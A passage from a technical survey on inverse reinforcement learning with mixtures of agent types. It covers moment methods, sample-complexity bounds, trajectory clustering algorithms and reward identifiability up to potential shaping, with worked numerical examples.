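| Second | 31% | −0.85λ |
| Second | 63% | 0 |
| Second | 6% | +0.85λ |

In the first population, nearly a third of the agents prefer yes and the rest prefer no. In the second, most agents are indifferent between the two. An algorithm that returned one population in place of the other would approximate the mixture very closely but get every reward wrong. Reward recovery starts from the separate policies, so the algorithm must identify each of them.

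Identifying the types can take many more samples than predicting well, even with only two types. If two equally common types differ by a gap d at each of two decisions, the covariance between the answers is d²/4. When the true gap is zero, an error of only 0.000025 in the covariance can therefore suggest a gap of 0.01. *Reward-Mixing MDPs with a Few Latent Contexts are Learnable*, by Jeongyeol Kwon and three colleagues, puts the number of samples generally needed to recover a two-type model to accuracy ε at about 1/ε⁴, whereas good predictions take about 1/ε². For ε = 0.01, that is 100 million samples compared with 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

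### Algorithms that learn

Freund and Mansour gave an efficient algorithm for two types. *Learning Mixtures of Product Distributions over Discrete Domains* (Feldman, O'Donnell and Servedio, 2008) describes it as a search along a line. Each type's policy is a point whose coordinates are the probabilities that it answers yes to each decision. The algorithm sets some decisions aside, uses them to find the line through the two points, and then looks for the pair of points on this line that makes the data most likely.

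In the running example, we could set aside the first decision. Its covariances with the other two decisions are 0.084 and 0.0504, a ratio of 5 to 3. The gaps between the types at those two decisions have the same ratio. The line therefore passes through the population's average, (0.60, 0.58), in the direction (5, 3), and contains both type A, at (0.8, 0.7), and type B, at (0.3, 0.4).

Three or more types generally do not lie on a line. Feldman and colleagues handle any fixed K by guessing a few of the unknowns and calculating the rest. In the simplest case, the method works as follows:

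1. Try every combination of mixing weights on a fine grid.
2. Estimate the share of agents who say yes at both decisions, for every pair of decisions.
3. Choose K key decisions and try every combination of the types' probabilities at them, again on a grid.
4. For each guess, solve linear equations for the probabilities at all the other decisions.
5. Convert each result into a proper mixture, and keep the one that makes the data most likely.

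For the running example, take the first two decisions as the key ones. If the guess is correct, type A's and type B's probabilities at the third decision, x and y, must satisfy

0.54x + 0.08y = 0.41 and 0.48x + 0.12y = 0.384.

The solution is x = 0.7 and y = 0.4. The rival population has equal weights and probabilities (0.92, 0.88) and (0.32, 0.32). It matches the first two decisions but gives x = 1.3 and y = −1.2, so it fails because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

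The algorithm takes time (n/ε)^O(K³) for n yes-or-no decisions, where O(K³) means at most a constant times K³. The error ε is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true and learned distributions, which is small only when the two give similar probabilities to every event. The exponent is large because the algorithm must guess K² probabilities from a grid that must become finer as K grows.

Feldman and colleagues assume nothing about separation or the smallest weight. With high probability, their algorithm produces a list of candidates in which at least one has nearly the true weights and policies, except perhaps for the policies of very rare types. But the last step chooses from this list by likelihood, and a candidate with quite different policies may predict just as well. The algorithm therefore guarantees learning a mixture that predicts well, but not recovering the true policies.

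Chen and Moitra reduced the time to K^O(K³) (n/ε)^O(K²). Their algorithm may output more than K types, so its output doesn't necessarily show how many there are. Both bounds grow polynomially in n when K is fixed, but neither guarantees a practical running time. With three types (K = 3), 20 decisions (n = 20) and ε = 0.1, setting all the hidden constants to 1 gives about 10^62 steps for the earlier algorithm and 4 × 10^33 for the later one.

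Feldman and colleagues also give evidence that the exponent has to grow with K. An algorithm that ran in polynomial time while K increased with n would also solve the well-known open problem of learning decision trees of increasing size.

### Fewer moments for subcubes

Mixtures of subcubes, which describe exact maximisers who break ties evenly, are much easier to learn. Chen and Moitra prove that moments of order up to 2 log K determine the distribution of the data. Up to factors that depend only on K, their algorithm takes time n^O(log K) multiplied by a power of 1/ε, and the number of samples it needs grows only as a power of (log n)/ε.

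When each type always gives the same answer at each decision, the logarithm comes from a counting argument. Two populations of K such types contain at most 2K distinct types, while d decisions allow 2^d patterns of answers. If 2^d > 2K, at least one pattern matches no type in either population. Let x be the answer at a decision, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no, and give each decision the factor x if the missing pattern has a yes there and 1 − x if it has a no. The product of these factors is zero for every type, so multiplying it out expresses the product of all d answers in terms of products of fewer answers. Populations that agree on all moments of order below d must therefore also agree on the moment for these d decisions. For eight types, 2^5 > 16, so agreement on moments up to order four is enough.

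The algorithm builds up a set of products that are linearly independent across the types, because testing every set of decisions would take time n^O(K log K). When it can't extend the set, it finds a few decisions and splits the agents by their answers to them. Within each group, the mixture has fewer subcubes, and the algorithm starts again on this smaller problem.

An observer who assumes perfect optimisation gets faster predictions but may still be unable to tell which rewards the agents have, because different collections of subcubes can fit the same data.

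### Hiding a mixture among coin tosses

Recovering general product mixtures requires higher-order moments, and a small example shows why. Suppose four equally common types face 100 yes-or-no decisions. At 97 of them, every type chooses yes with probability 1/2. At the other three, the types choose yes with these probabilities:

| Type | First special decision | Second special decision | Third special decision |
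|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Half of all agents say yes at each special decision, and a quarter say yes at both decisions in any pair of them, as if they had tossed coins. Only the share saying yes at all three differs from what coin tosses would give, at 0.152 instead of 0.125. The lower moments therefore don't show which three decisions are special, and there are 161,700 possible triples.

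In this pattern, the number of special decisions grows only as log K. Chen and Moitra found a more efficient pattern, in which K types can match coin tosses on all moments up to order c√K, for some constant c. They use it to prove a limit on statistical query algorithms, which work from estimated population averages instead of individual records. If each average may be wrong by about n^(−√K/3) and the algorithm must learn the distribution to within K^(−c√K), it needs at least n^(c'√K) queries, where c' is another constant. The limit applies only when the required error is this small.

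### How separation makes identification possible

The synthetic-bit method of Gordon and colleagues came with the first explicit bound on the computation needed for identification. It requires 3K − 3 decisions with a separation of at least ζ. Ignoring the dependence on the smallest weight, the method needs (1/ζ)^O(K² log K) samples, and the computation after sampling takes 2^O(K²) n^O(K) steps. With only 2K − 1 separated decisions, the minimum that identifies such mixtures in general, the exponent in the number of samples rises to O(K³).

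The analysis also connects prediction with identifying the mixture. If two mixtures with enough separated decisions differ by η in their weights or policies, some moment must differ by roughly η ζ^O(K² log K) or more. A learning algorithm that predicts more accurately than this therefore also identifies the mixture, even if it was not designed to.

In 2023, a group with many of the same members brought the cost close to its minimum. Gordon and colleagues assume 2K − 1 decisions that are all ζ-separated, and a lower bound w_min on every mixing weight. For any ε below ζ/2, their algorithm finds all the weights and probabilities to within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, from

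(1/ζ)^O(K) (1/w_min)^O(1) (1/ε²) log(1/δ)

samples. The calculation on the resulting moments takes time exponential in K. If there are more than 2K − 1 decisions and the observer knows which are separated, the number of samples grows by a factor of log n and the time by a factor of n. If the observer has to search for the separated decisions, the factor in the time becomes n^2K, although the search needs no more samples.

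The algorithm is a version of Jennrich's that puts K − 1 decisions in each of two groups and one in the third. The improvement comes mostly from a better bound on how nearly dependent the types can be. With three types and two decisions, we can subtract type 1's probability of yes from the answer at the first decision and type 2's from the answer at the second, then multiply the results. The average of this product is zero for types 1 and 2. For type 3, it is the product of two gaps, each at least ζ in size. With K types, K − 1 decisions are enough to make the average zero for all but one type, and that type's average is at least ζ^(K−1) in size.

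The observer doesn't know which probabilities to subtract, but the existence of such a product means that no type can be too close to a weighted sum of the others. Gordon and colleagues turn this into a bound on the smallest singular value of a group's Hadamard extension, which is greater than

(1/√K) (ζ/(2√5))^(K−1).

For five types and ζ = 0.1, this is about 10^−7. Jennrich's algorithm divides by a matrix that contains the extensions of both groups, so the guarantee requires sampling errors much smaller than this. The guarantee is a worst-case bound, and many mixtures are better conditioned.

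### Why no algorithm can do much better

Gordon and colleagues show that some requirement of this form is unavoidable. Their construction keeps the policies fixed and changes only the weights, in a way that leaves the low-order moments unchanged.

Suppose five types say yes with probabilities 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 and 0.08 at every decision, and each has a weight of 0.2. Adding 0.01 times the alternating binomial coefficients 1, −4, 6, −4 and 1 changes the weights to 0.21, 0.16, 0.26, 0.16 and 0.21. The first three moments of the yes probability stay the same. The fourth changes by 0.01 × 24 × 0.02⁴, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸, and the higher ones change by less. The third type's share of the population therefore rises by six percentage points with almost no effect on the data.

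In general, the first moment to change is of order K − 1, by an amount proportional to ζ^(K−1). For ζ ≤ 1/(8K) and w_min ≤ 1/(4K), the proof gives two mixtures of K types that satisfy all the assumptions and differ by more than ε in their weights, while no moment over 2K − 1 decisions differs by more than (Kζ)^Ω(K) ε. Here Ω(K) means at least a constant times K. The condition on ε is that it be smaller than both ζ and w_min/(4√K). Any method therefore needs at least about

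(1/(Kζ))^Ω(K) (1/ε)

samples. More computation does not help, because the limit is on the data.

If ζ is smaller than 1/K by a factor of at least some fixed power of K, and w_min is not extremely small, the upper and lower bounds have the same form in ζ and K. Near the largest possible separation, the upper bound is exponential in K log K, but the lower bound is only exponential in K.

### What changes with trajectories

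These bounds assume that every sample includes an answer at every decision, but a trajectory includes only the decisions the agent reached. Suppose identification requires nine decisions, as it can with five types, and an agent reaches each with probability 1/2, independently. Then only about one agent in 512 reaches all nine. Dividing by the probability of the path corrects the bias but does not supply the missing records, so the observer needs about 512 times as many trajectories to estimate the ninth-order moment equally well. The theorem requires every moment to be accurate, so the rarest combination of states determines how many trajectories are needed. If the environment makes a combination impossible, no number of trajectories is enough to estimate its moment.

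The separation assumption is also a poor fit, because ζ depends only on the most similar pair of types at each decision. At the station, ζ is zero for both the stairs and the platform, so the bound is infinite even though the mixture is identifiable. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that no one knows how to derive sample bounds from the weaker conditions that cover such cases.

They are more hopeful about typical mixtures. Their algorithm works whenever one decision separates all the types and two other groups of decisions have well-conditioned extensions. The resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of decisions used. Types in general position need only about 2 log₂K decisions, so for them the growth could be only polynomial in K. But policies that come from rewards with few features may not be in general position.

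Another option is to accept some confusion between types that hardly differ. Transportation distance measures how far the weight on the estimated types must move to match the true ones. Splitting one type into two nearly identical ones adds almost nothing to this distance. Researchers have shown that using this measure removes the need for separation between types when agents visit a single state repeatedly. Gordon and colleagues list as an open question whether the same holds when the decisions differ from one another.

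Even a good estimate of the policies can be too inaccurate to recover the rewards. At a temperature of 0.1, advantages of 0.9 and 0.8 for turning left give probabilities that differ by only 0.0002, so a policy error of that size shifts the inferred advantage by about 0.1. When agents rarely make mistakes, a bound of ε on the policy error therefore ensures accurate rewards only if ε is very small.

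### When the rewards are visible

A reward-mixing MDP poses a similar statistical problem for a learner that chooses its own actions. At the start of each episode, the environment draws one of M reward functions, with unknown probabilities, and doesn't reveal which. The learner acts for H steps and receives a reward signal after each action. The signal's distribution depends on the state, the action and the hidden reward function, but the transition probabilities are the same in every episode. The learner observes rewards directly instead of inferring them from someone's behaviour. It tries to collect as much reward as possible, so it may use early signals to guess which reward function applies.

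Here the hidden reward function corresponds to the type, each pair of state and action corresponds to a decision, and the signal corresponds to the answer. A moment is the probability of receiving particular signals at particular pairs, averaged over the hidden draw. The algorithm of Kwon and colleagues, called EM² for "estimate and match moments", has no connection with expectation-maximization. It has three steps:

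1. Explore the environment to estimate all moments up to order d = min(2M − 1, H). Collect more data on combinations of pairs that some policy can easily visit in one episode.
2. Search for a model with M reward functions whose moments match the estimates, allowing larger errors where there are fewer data.
3. Compute the best policy for this model and use it.

The learned model may be wrong but still good enough for choosing actions. In an environment without loops, for example, the learner can never visit the same state-action pair twice in an episode, so it cannot estimate the moments that repeat a pair, and the reward functions may not be identifiable. An error in a moment affects the choice of actions only if some policy can visit all the pairs involved, and the learner can measure those moments. The errors are still a problem for an observer who wants to know the agents' rewards.

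The order 2M − 1 comes from an induction that Kwon and colleagues adapt from Chen and Moitra. They compare the true model with the matched one for a fixed first signal. Among the 2M reward functions in the two models, the one least likely to produce this signal does so with probability l. The proof splits every reward function's probability of the signal into l and an excess. In the part with l, the two models keep their weights and have one fewer step left. In the part with the excess, there is one fewer reward function to compare, because the least likely one has no excess. Repeating the split ends with one reward function in each model, or with so few steps left that the matched moments cover the rest of the episode. If the moments match to within δ, the probabilities of whole episodes differ by at most (4HZ)^d δ in total under any policy, where Z is the number of possible signals.

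With S states and A actions, the algorithm finds a policy within ε of the best after about (SA)^d/ε² episodes, multiplied by logarithmic factors and the dth power of a polynomial in d, H and Z. For 10 states, four actions and at least five steps, (SA)^d is 64,000 for two reward functions and about 100 million for three.

If there are two equally likely reward functions, d = 2 is enough. The formula for t in the running example shows why, since it contains the difference between the two weights. When the weights are equal, the third central moment is zero, so the first two orders determine the third. The required order also falls, to about 2P log M, if every signal has a probability that is a multiple of 1/P. The argument is similar to the one for subcubes.

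For the general case, Kwon and colleagues prove that some problems require (SA)^Ω(√M)/ε² episodes when ε is below M^(−C√M), for some constant C. Their example works like a combination lock. Each step has one correct action, and any other action produces a coin toss as its signal. The correct actions produce signals from the mixture whose moments match those of coin tosses except the highest. A learner that gets even one action wrong sees only coin tosses. With the four types in the table above, three steps and ten actions, a learner would have to try about 1,000 sequences and repeat the right one often enough to distinguish 0.152 from 0.125.

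The difficulty is that the learner sees only the signals for the actions it takes. Kwon and colleagues point out that if it saw the signals for every state and action at each step, a number of episodes polynomial in M would be enough, although the calculation would take time exponential in the number of samples. Even for EM², no one has found an efficient way to carry out the second step, and trying every candidate model may take time exponential in SA.

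## When can trajectories be sorted by type first?

Moment methods can recover types from trajectories too short to label, but they may need an enormous number of trajectories. A simpler method works if each trajectory is long enough to reveal its type. The observer sorts the trajectories by type, estimates the mixing weights from the group sizes, and runs ordinary IRL on each group.

### How long is long enough?

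Suppose for now that the observer knows the policies and weights in the running example and only wants to label the agents. The best rule gives each agent the type with the higher posterior probability. Writing P_A(τ) and P_B(τ) for the probability of a trajectory under each type, the rule's error rate is

Σ_τ min(w_A P_A(τ), w_B P_B(τ)) ≤ √(w_A w_B) Σ_τ √(P_A(τ) P_B(τ)).

The inequality holds because the smaller of two positive numbers is never more than the square root of their product. The sum on the right is the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 if the types behave identically and 0 if they never produce the same trajectory.

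For independent decisions, the coefficient is the product of one factor per decision. The first decision's factor is √(0.9 × 0.2) + √(0.1 × 0.8) = 0.707, and the other two are 0.864 and 0.953, so the product is 0.583. Multiplying this by √0.24 gives an upper bound of about 0.29 on the chance of mislabelling an agent after one pass through the three decisions. This bound is loose, since the exact error, found by adding up the smaller entry in each row of the table of answer patterns, is 0.139. After ten passes the bound falls to about 0.002, or 22 agents in 10,000.

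Sorting too early distorts the estimated policies as well as the labels. After one pass, the best rule assigns an agent to type A if it said yes at the first decision and at least once more. Every agent in group A said yes at the first decision, so the estimated probability of yes there is 1 instead of 0.9. In group B it is 0.15 instead of 0.2. Under the soft-optimal model, a probability of 1 would imply an infinite preference for yes. Collecting more agents does not help, because the rule sorts them by the same answers that the observer then uses to estimate the policies.

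Chen, Daskalakis and colleagues (2024), in *Near-Optimal Learning and Planning in Separated Latent MDPs*, prove a similar bound for K hidden types. They study a learner in an environment whose transition probabilities depend on a hidden draw, but the argument also works for hidden policies. The transition probabilities that the types share pass through the square root unchanged, because √(P × P) = P. If every two policies differ by at least δ in every state, measured by the largest difference in the probability of any set of actions, the error is at most K exp(−δ²T/2) after T actions. A trajectory of length

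T ≥ 2 log(K/ε)/δ²

is therefore enough for an error of ε. With five types, δ = 0.2 and ε = 0.01, this comes to 311 actions.

Much shorter trajectories can make the types very hard to recover by any method. For any power n, Chen and colleagues construct two populations that share no policy, each with at most K types whose policies are at least δ apart. For agents who repeatedly visit one state, their result implies that the probability of any event over c log(K)/δ² visits differs by at most K^(−n) between the populations. This holds when δ is small and K is large, and c is a small constant that depends on n. Telling the populations apart would therefore take at least about K^n agents. Following each agent for a constant factor longer would make it possible to label them one by one.

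Longer trajectories can replace a very large number of agents. When two types turn left with probabilities 0.711 and 0.690, estimating the third central moment from three forks took more than a trillion trajectories. If each agent instead passes about 15,000 such forks, the bound on mislabelling falls to 1%.

Sorting also works better when routes overlap. At the station, the sample bounds for moment methods are infinite, but labelling requires only that some decision separates each pair of types. If the four types are equally common and the observer follows each traveller for 20 journeys, the bound on mislabelling is 0.4%.

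### Finding the groups without knowing the policies

In practice the observer does not know the policies and has to compare trajectories with one another. A natural measure is the squared difference between two agents' action frequencies, but sampling noise inflates it. If two type A agents each make the first decision ten times, the squared difference between how often they choose yes, as a fraction of those decisions, averages 0.018, even though their policies are identical. This is much smaller than the squared gap of 0.49 between A and B, but in an environment with hundreds of state-action pairs these errors add up and can hide the differences between types.

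Kausik and colleagues give an algorithm that deals with this noise. They wrote it for agents whose environments differ, so it compares the frequencies of next states rather than actions:

1. Divide the trajectories into two sets, one for finding subspaces and one for clustering. Cut each trajectory into four equal segments and keep the second and fourth. The gap between them makes the two segments nearly independent.
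2. For each trajectory, segment and state-action pair, compute how often each next state followed.
3. For each state-action pair, multiply the column of frequencies from one segment by the row of frequencies from the other. Average the resulting matrices over trajectories and keep the K leading eigenvectors.
4. For two trajectories, subtract their frequencies within each segment and project both differences onto the subspace spanned by the eigenvectors. The inner product of the two projections estimates the squared distance at that state-action pair. Keep the largest value over all pairs that occur often enough.
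5. Link every two trajectories whose distance is below a threshold, then find the groups by spectral clustering, which uses eigenvectors to divide a network into densely linked parts.
6. If the trajectories are too short for exact clustering, refine the groups by expectation-maximization (EM). Start it from softened labels, which put 80% of the weight on a trajectory's group and spread the other 20% evenly over all K.
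7. Estimate the transition probabilities and mixing weights by counting within each group. Assign the trajectories set aside in the first step to the closest group.

Using two segments removes the inflation. If two agents have the same type, the difference between them in each segment is only noise, and the product of two independent noises averages to zero. Projecting onto the subspace reduces the noise, because the next-state distributions of K types span at most K dimensions and the algorithm can discard the noise in all other directions. The algorithm estimates the subspace from all the agents' data, so no single trajectory has to be long enough to determine it.

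The guarantee rests on two assumptions. Under each type's policy, the frequencies of state-action pairs must settle down to long-run values, and the mixing time t_mix measures how many steps this takes. For any two types, there must also be a state-action pair that both visit with long-run frequency at least α, and at which their next-state distributions are at least Δ apart in Euclidean distance. With w_min for the smallest mixing weight and S for the number of states, the algorithm labels every trajectory correctly with probability at least 1 − δ', given about

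K² S log(1/δ') / (w_min² α³ Δ⁸)

trajectories in each set, each of length about

K^(3/2) t_mix / (Δ⁶ α³),

up to constants and, for the length, logarithmic factors.

The number of trajectories grows only linearly with the number of states, and neither formula contains K in an exponent. But similar types still require far more data, since halving Δ multiplies the number of trajectories by 256 and their length by 64. Kausik and colleagues call the powers of Δ conservative. They also stress that the length does not depend explicitly on the numbers of states and actions, but it may depend on them through α. If an agent divides its time evenly among 225 state-action pairs, α is 1/225 and 1/α³ is more than 11 million.

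They tested the algorithm on a 64-cell grid with two types of environment. One was ordinary, and the other tended to push the agent towards the worst neighbouring cell. With 1,000 trajectories, the full method labelled 96.6% of them correctly on average, compared with 73.2% for EM from random starts, which often stopped at a poor local solution. The method's errors before refinement fell sharply once trajectories exceeded 60 to 70 steps, which is two to three times the mixing time. The choice of subspace was essential, since a random one worked well only with about 50 of the 64 possible dimensions.

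Choosing the threshold requires judgement. Distances between trajectories of the same type cluster near zero, while distances between trajectories of different types form further clusters at larger values. Kausik and colleagues look at a histogram of the distances and choose a value between the first two clusters. In their experiment, the histogram had a spurious peak, and a threshold beyond it gave much lower accuracy. Lee, Jedra and colleagues (2025) object in *Near-Optimal Clustering in Mixture of Markov Chains* that the algorithm relies on quantities that are often unknown in practice.

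### Agents who share an environment

The guarantee does not directly cover agents who differ only in their rewards. These agents share the same transition probabilities, so Δ is zero at every state-action pair, the bounds are infinite, and the algorithm finds no difference between the types. The grid experiment tested the opposite case, with one policy in two environments. Kausik and colleagues also offer an optional second distance that could detect differences between policies. It is based on how often each trajectory visits each state-action pair, and the guarantee does not cover it.

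One way to avoid the problem is to ignore the actions, as the method for trails of three states does. Within a type, the state sequence is a Markov chain because, once the current state is known, the past affects neither the agent's choice nor its next state.

The algorithm treats a Markov chain as an MDP with only one action, so the guarantee applies to these chains. In this case, the guarantee requires that for any two types, there is a state that both visit often and where their transition probabilities differ.

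This loses some of the evidence, because the difference between two types' next-state distributions is

Σ_a (π_k(a|s) − π_j(a|s)) P(·|s,a).

The difference between the types is zero if the actions on which they differ lead to the same place. The stairs and the escalator at the station both lead to the hall, so you can't tell from the state sequence who is in a hurry. Randomness in the environment also shrinks the difference. In the earlier example, yes at the first decision leads to the second with probability 0.9, and no with probability 0.1. The gap of 0.7 between types A and B therefore shrinks to 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 in where they go. If those probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, the gap would be only 0.14, a fifth of 0.7. Reducing Δ to a fifth multiplies the bound on the number of trajectories by about 390,000.

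Another way is to treat each state-action pair as a single state. The pairs also form a Markov chain, which moves from (s,a) to (s',a') with probability P(s'|s,a) π_k(a'|s'). This method keeps all the evidence, but it raises the number of states in the bound from S to SA. It also lowers α, because each pair occurs less often than its state.

For this chain of pairs, a result of Lee and colleagues gives a clean measure of how hard the sorting is. They prove a lower bound on the errors of any algorithm that still works when the group sizes change slightly. As trajectories get longer, the difficulty depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the types' transition probabilities, averaged over the states that an agent visits. In the chain of pairs the environment cancels from this divergence, leaving

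D_kj = Σ_s d_k(s) Σ_a π_k(a|s) log(π_k(a|s)/π_j(a|s)),

where d_k(s) is the share of its time that type k spends in state s. A state helps to distinguish the types only if they act differently there and the agent visits it often. To label essentially all of N trajectories correctly, their length must grow at least as fast as log(N)/D, where D is the smallest divergence between any two types.

Lee and colleagues also give an algorithm that comes close to this limit when there are enough trajectories and they are long enough. It turns each trajectory into a vector of transition frequencies, scaled so that the noise is similar in every state, and applies spectral clustering. It then estimates each group's transition probabilities and reassigns each trajectory once, to the group whose probabilities make it most likely. Unlike the earlier algorithm, it needs little advance knowledge of the types.

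Both guarantees require agents to keep moving around the environment, but many agents with goals do not. A traveller who boards a train, for example, does not return to the entrance to choose again. If each type ends up at its own destination and stays there, the types' long-run frequencies do not overlap, so the second assumption of Kausik and colleagues fails. These types would still be easy to sort by where the agents finished.

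### Sorting by policy

An observer who knows that all the trajectories come from the same environment can sort them directly by their actions. *Policy-Based Trajectory Clustering in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and Du, 2025) assigns each trajectory to one of K policies to maximise the total log-probability of the data. The transition probabilities are the same for every policy, so they cancel, as they do in Bayes' rule, and the objective contains only action probabilities.

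Hu and colleagues' algorithm, PG-Kmeans, starts by grouping the trajectories at random. It fits a policy to the actions in each group, moves every trajectory to the policy under which its actions are most likely, and repeats until no trajectory moves. Every round that moves a trajectory improves the objective, and there are finitely many groupings, so the algorithm must stop. In principle this could take about K^N rounds for K groups and N trajectories, but in the experiments it took fewer than 20. The final grouping depended heavily on the random start, so they ran the algorithm several times and kept the best result. It also worked better when they started with too many groups and merged some afterwards.

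If each agent always takes the same action in a given state, sorting trajectories by type is equivalent to colouring a graph. Each trajectory is a point, and a line connects any two trajectories that have different actions in a state they share. A valid grouping into K policies is a colouring with K colours in which no line joins two points of the same colour. Deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

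There may also be many valid colourings. If one agent turns left at a fork, another turns right and a third never reaches the fork, the third fits equally well with either. Soft-optimal agents of the same type sometimes choose differently, so different choices don't prove that two agents are of different types. Trajectories that share no states still contain no direct evidence about whether they belong together.

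Neural networks can sort trajectories by type when the states are continuous. *Dataset Clustering for Improved Offline Policy Learning* (2024) reports an average adjusted Rand index of 0.987 on simulated control tasks. This index is 1 for a perfect grouping and about 0 for a random one. The method also estimates the number of groups. Policies trained on data from a single behaviour usually performed better than those trained on the mixture, although they had fewer examples.

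### Decisions without an agent's name

Sorting is hardest when the data doesn't show which decisions came from the same agent. Stock exchanges, for example, publish orders without the traders' names. Coletta, Vyetrenko and Balch (2023), in *K-SHAP*, try to group such anonymous state-action pairs by strategy. They first train one model on all the data to predict the action from the state. For each observation, they then calculate the SHAP value of each state feature, which is the average change in the prediction when the model gains access to that feature. Finally, they use K-means to cluster observations with similar SHAP values.

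In a simulated market with three strategies and 127 traders, K-SHAP's adjusted Rand index was 0.50, compared with 0.13 for the best competing method. With six strategies and 5,157 traders, the scores were 0.15 and 0.07. In two markets with only two trained agents, the basic version of K-SHAP scored close to zero, but compressing the SHAP values to two dimensions first raised the scores to 0.42 and 0.25.

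The method relies on the state to reveal the strategy. The model's prediction depends only on the state, so two observations in the same state receive the same SHAP values even if the agents acted differently. Exact repeats of a state may be rare in a market with many numerical features, but at the fork every observation has the same state, so the method would put all the agents in one group. No method could do better there with anonymous data, because identifying the types requires linking at least two decisions by the same agent. Coletta and colleagues ran a similar test with one player who always cooperates and another who always betrays. The groups were random without any information about the state, but perfect when the state included the time step and the opponent's previous action.

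### Sorting by behaviour before learning rewards

Mone, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2026) apply the whole strategy to simulated robots in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, CoMI-IRL, sorts the trajectories before learning any rewards and does not need K as an input. Most other methods for several rewards judge how similar trajectories are by which reward would explain them.

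A transformer neural network maps each trajectory to a point on a sphere. During training, it processes each trajectory twice, randomly switching off some of its units each time. Training adjusts the network's weights to bring the two resulting points together and push points from different trajectories apart. It also pulls the points for short segments towards the trajectory they came from. The method then links each point to its nearest neighbours to form a graph, and treats each separate or densely linked part of the graph as a group. An ordinary IRL algorithm then learns one reward function from each group.

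Mone and colleagues trained three or six policies for each of five robots and recorded 100 trajectories from each policy. They mainly compared their method with Ess-InfoGAIL, which learns the groups and rewards together and needs K and a few labelled examples. The table gives the adjusted Rand index for each method. Ess-InfoGAIL and K-means were given the correct K.

| Robot | Trained policies | CoMI-IRL | Ess-InfoGAIL | K-means on the original trajectories |
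|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.26 |
| Pusher | 6 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
| Walker2D | 3 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

The new method was at least as accurate as the others on every robot, but K-means was sufficient for Pusher and Hopper. Ess-InfoGAIL did much worse when K, the number of groups, was incorrect. On Hopper, its score fell from 1.00 with three groups to 0.13 with twelve.

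Reacher is a robot arm that has to bring its fingertip to a target. CoMI-IRL found twelve groups instead of six because it split each policy's trajectories by whether the elbow bent up or down. Mone and colleagues see this as a discovery about the data, and it does let a user choose how the arm should bend. But the split is a mistake for recovering rewards, since the true reward depends only on the fingertip. Like the two shoppers who walk differently to the same store, the two groups from each policy share the same reward. Counting the groups would also give twice the true number of types.

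The learned rewards on Reacher reflect the split. The researchers measured each reward's distance from the true reward on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means the two match perfectly once both are in a standard form. The rewards from the twelve groups averaged 0.71, worse than the 0.62 for Ess-InfoGAIL with six groups. Merging the two rewards for each target, by taking the larger value at each point, reduced the average to 0.54, but an observer without labels would first have to work out which groups to merge.

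Even perfect sorting did not produce accurate rewards. On Pusher, Hopper and HalfCheetah, where every trajectory was in the right group, the smallest average distances were 0.34, 0.56 and 0.37. Ess-InfoGAIL's best results on the same robots were 0.64, 0.68 and 0.62. The remaining errors arose after sorting, when an ordinary IRL algorithm inferred a reward from the behaviour of a single type.

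## When does a policy reveal the reward behind it?

Suppose that the observer knows a type's policy exactly. To see which part of the reward it leaves open, take logarithms of the soft-optimal policy, π(a|s) = exp((Q(s,a) − V(s))/λ). This gives Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s). But Q(s,a) is also the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, so

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s')],

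where E[V(s')] is the average of V over the states that can follow action a in state s. The observer knows everything on the right except V and perhaps λ.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that every choice of V gives a reward that produces the policy. If we choose any number V(s) for each state and define r by the formula, then Q(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s). It follows that λ log Σ_a exp(Q(s,a)/λ) = V(s) + λ log Σ_a π(a|s) = V(s), because the action probabilities sum to 1. The chosen V therefore solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward. That equation has only one solution, so V is the agent's value function under r, and π is its soft-optimal policy.

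With 25 states and nine actions, a reward function has 225 numbers. The policy gives 200 independent equations, which leaves 25 free numbers, the value of V at each state. Each type has its own V, so five types leave 125 free numbers.

### The rewards in the running example

In the running example, an agent's answers do not affect where it goes next, so the V terms cancel and the reward advantage of yes over no is λ log(π(yes)/π(no)). At a temperature of 1, the advantages are as follows.

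| | First decision | Second decision | Third decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 2.20 | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| Type B | −1.39 | −0.85 | −0.41 |

These six numbers are the same for every V. The policies do not determine the level of the rewards at each decision. For example, type A's rewards for yes and no at the second decision could be 1.39 and 0, or 101.39 and 100. The level makes no difference as long as every agent has to make all three decisions. If agents could skip the second decision, the observer could not predict which of them would.

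### Potential shaping and scale

Two rewards that fit the same policy differ by Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s')], where Φ is the difference between the two choices of V. Adding a term of this form is called potential shaping. Suppose Φ is 1 in the station hall and 0 everywhere else, with γ = 0.9. Shaping subtracts 0.9 from the reward for an action that takes travellers into the hall and adds 1 to the reward for whatever they do there. The 1 comes a step later, so it is worth 0.9 at the time of entering and the two changes cancel. Over an endless trajectory, all the added terms cancel except Φ(s_0), which depends only on where the agent started. Kang credits the economists Magnac and Thesmar with showing in 2002 that potential shaping is the only ambiguity in the reward when the temperature, discount factor and transition probabilities are known.

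Shaping does more harm when actions affect later states. Take the modified route in which an agent that says yes at the first decision reaches the second with probability 0.9, and an agent that says no reaches it with probability 0.1. Let D be the value of reaching the second decision minus the value of going elsewhere. For type A, with λ = 1 and γ = 0.9,

r(yes) − r(no) = 2.20 − 0.9 × (0.9 − 0.1) × D = 2.20 − 0.72D.

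Two explanations fit type A's policy exactly. If D is zero, type A says yes because it likes saying yes. If D is 3.05, it doesn't care about the answer and says yes only to reach the second decision.

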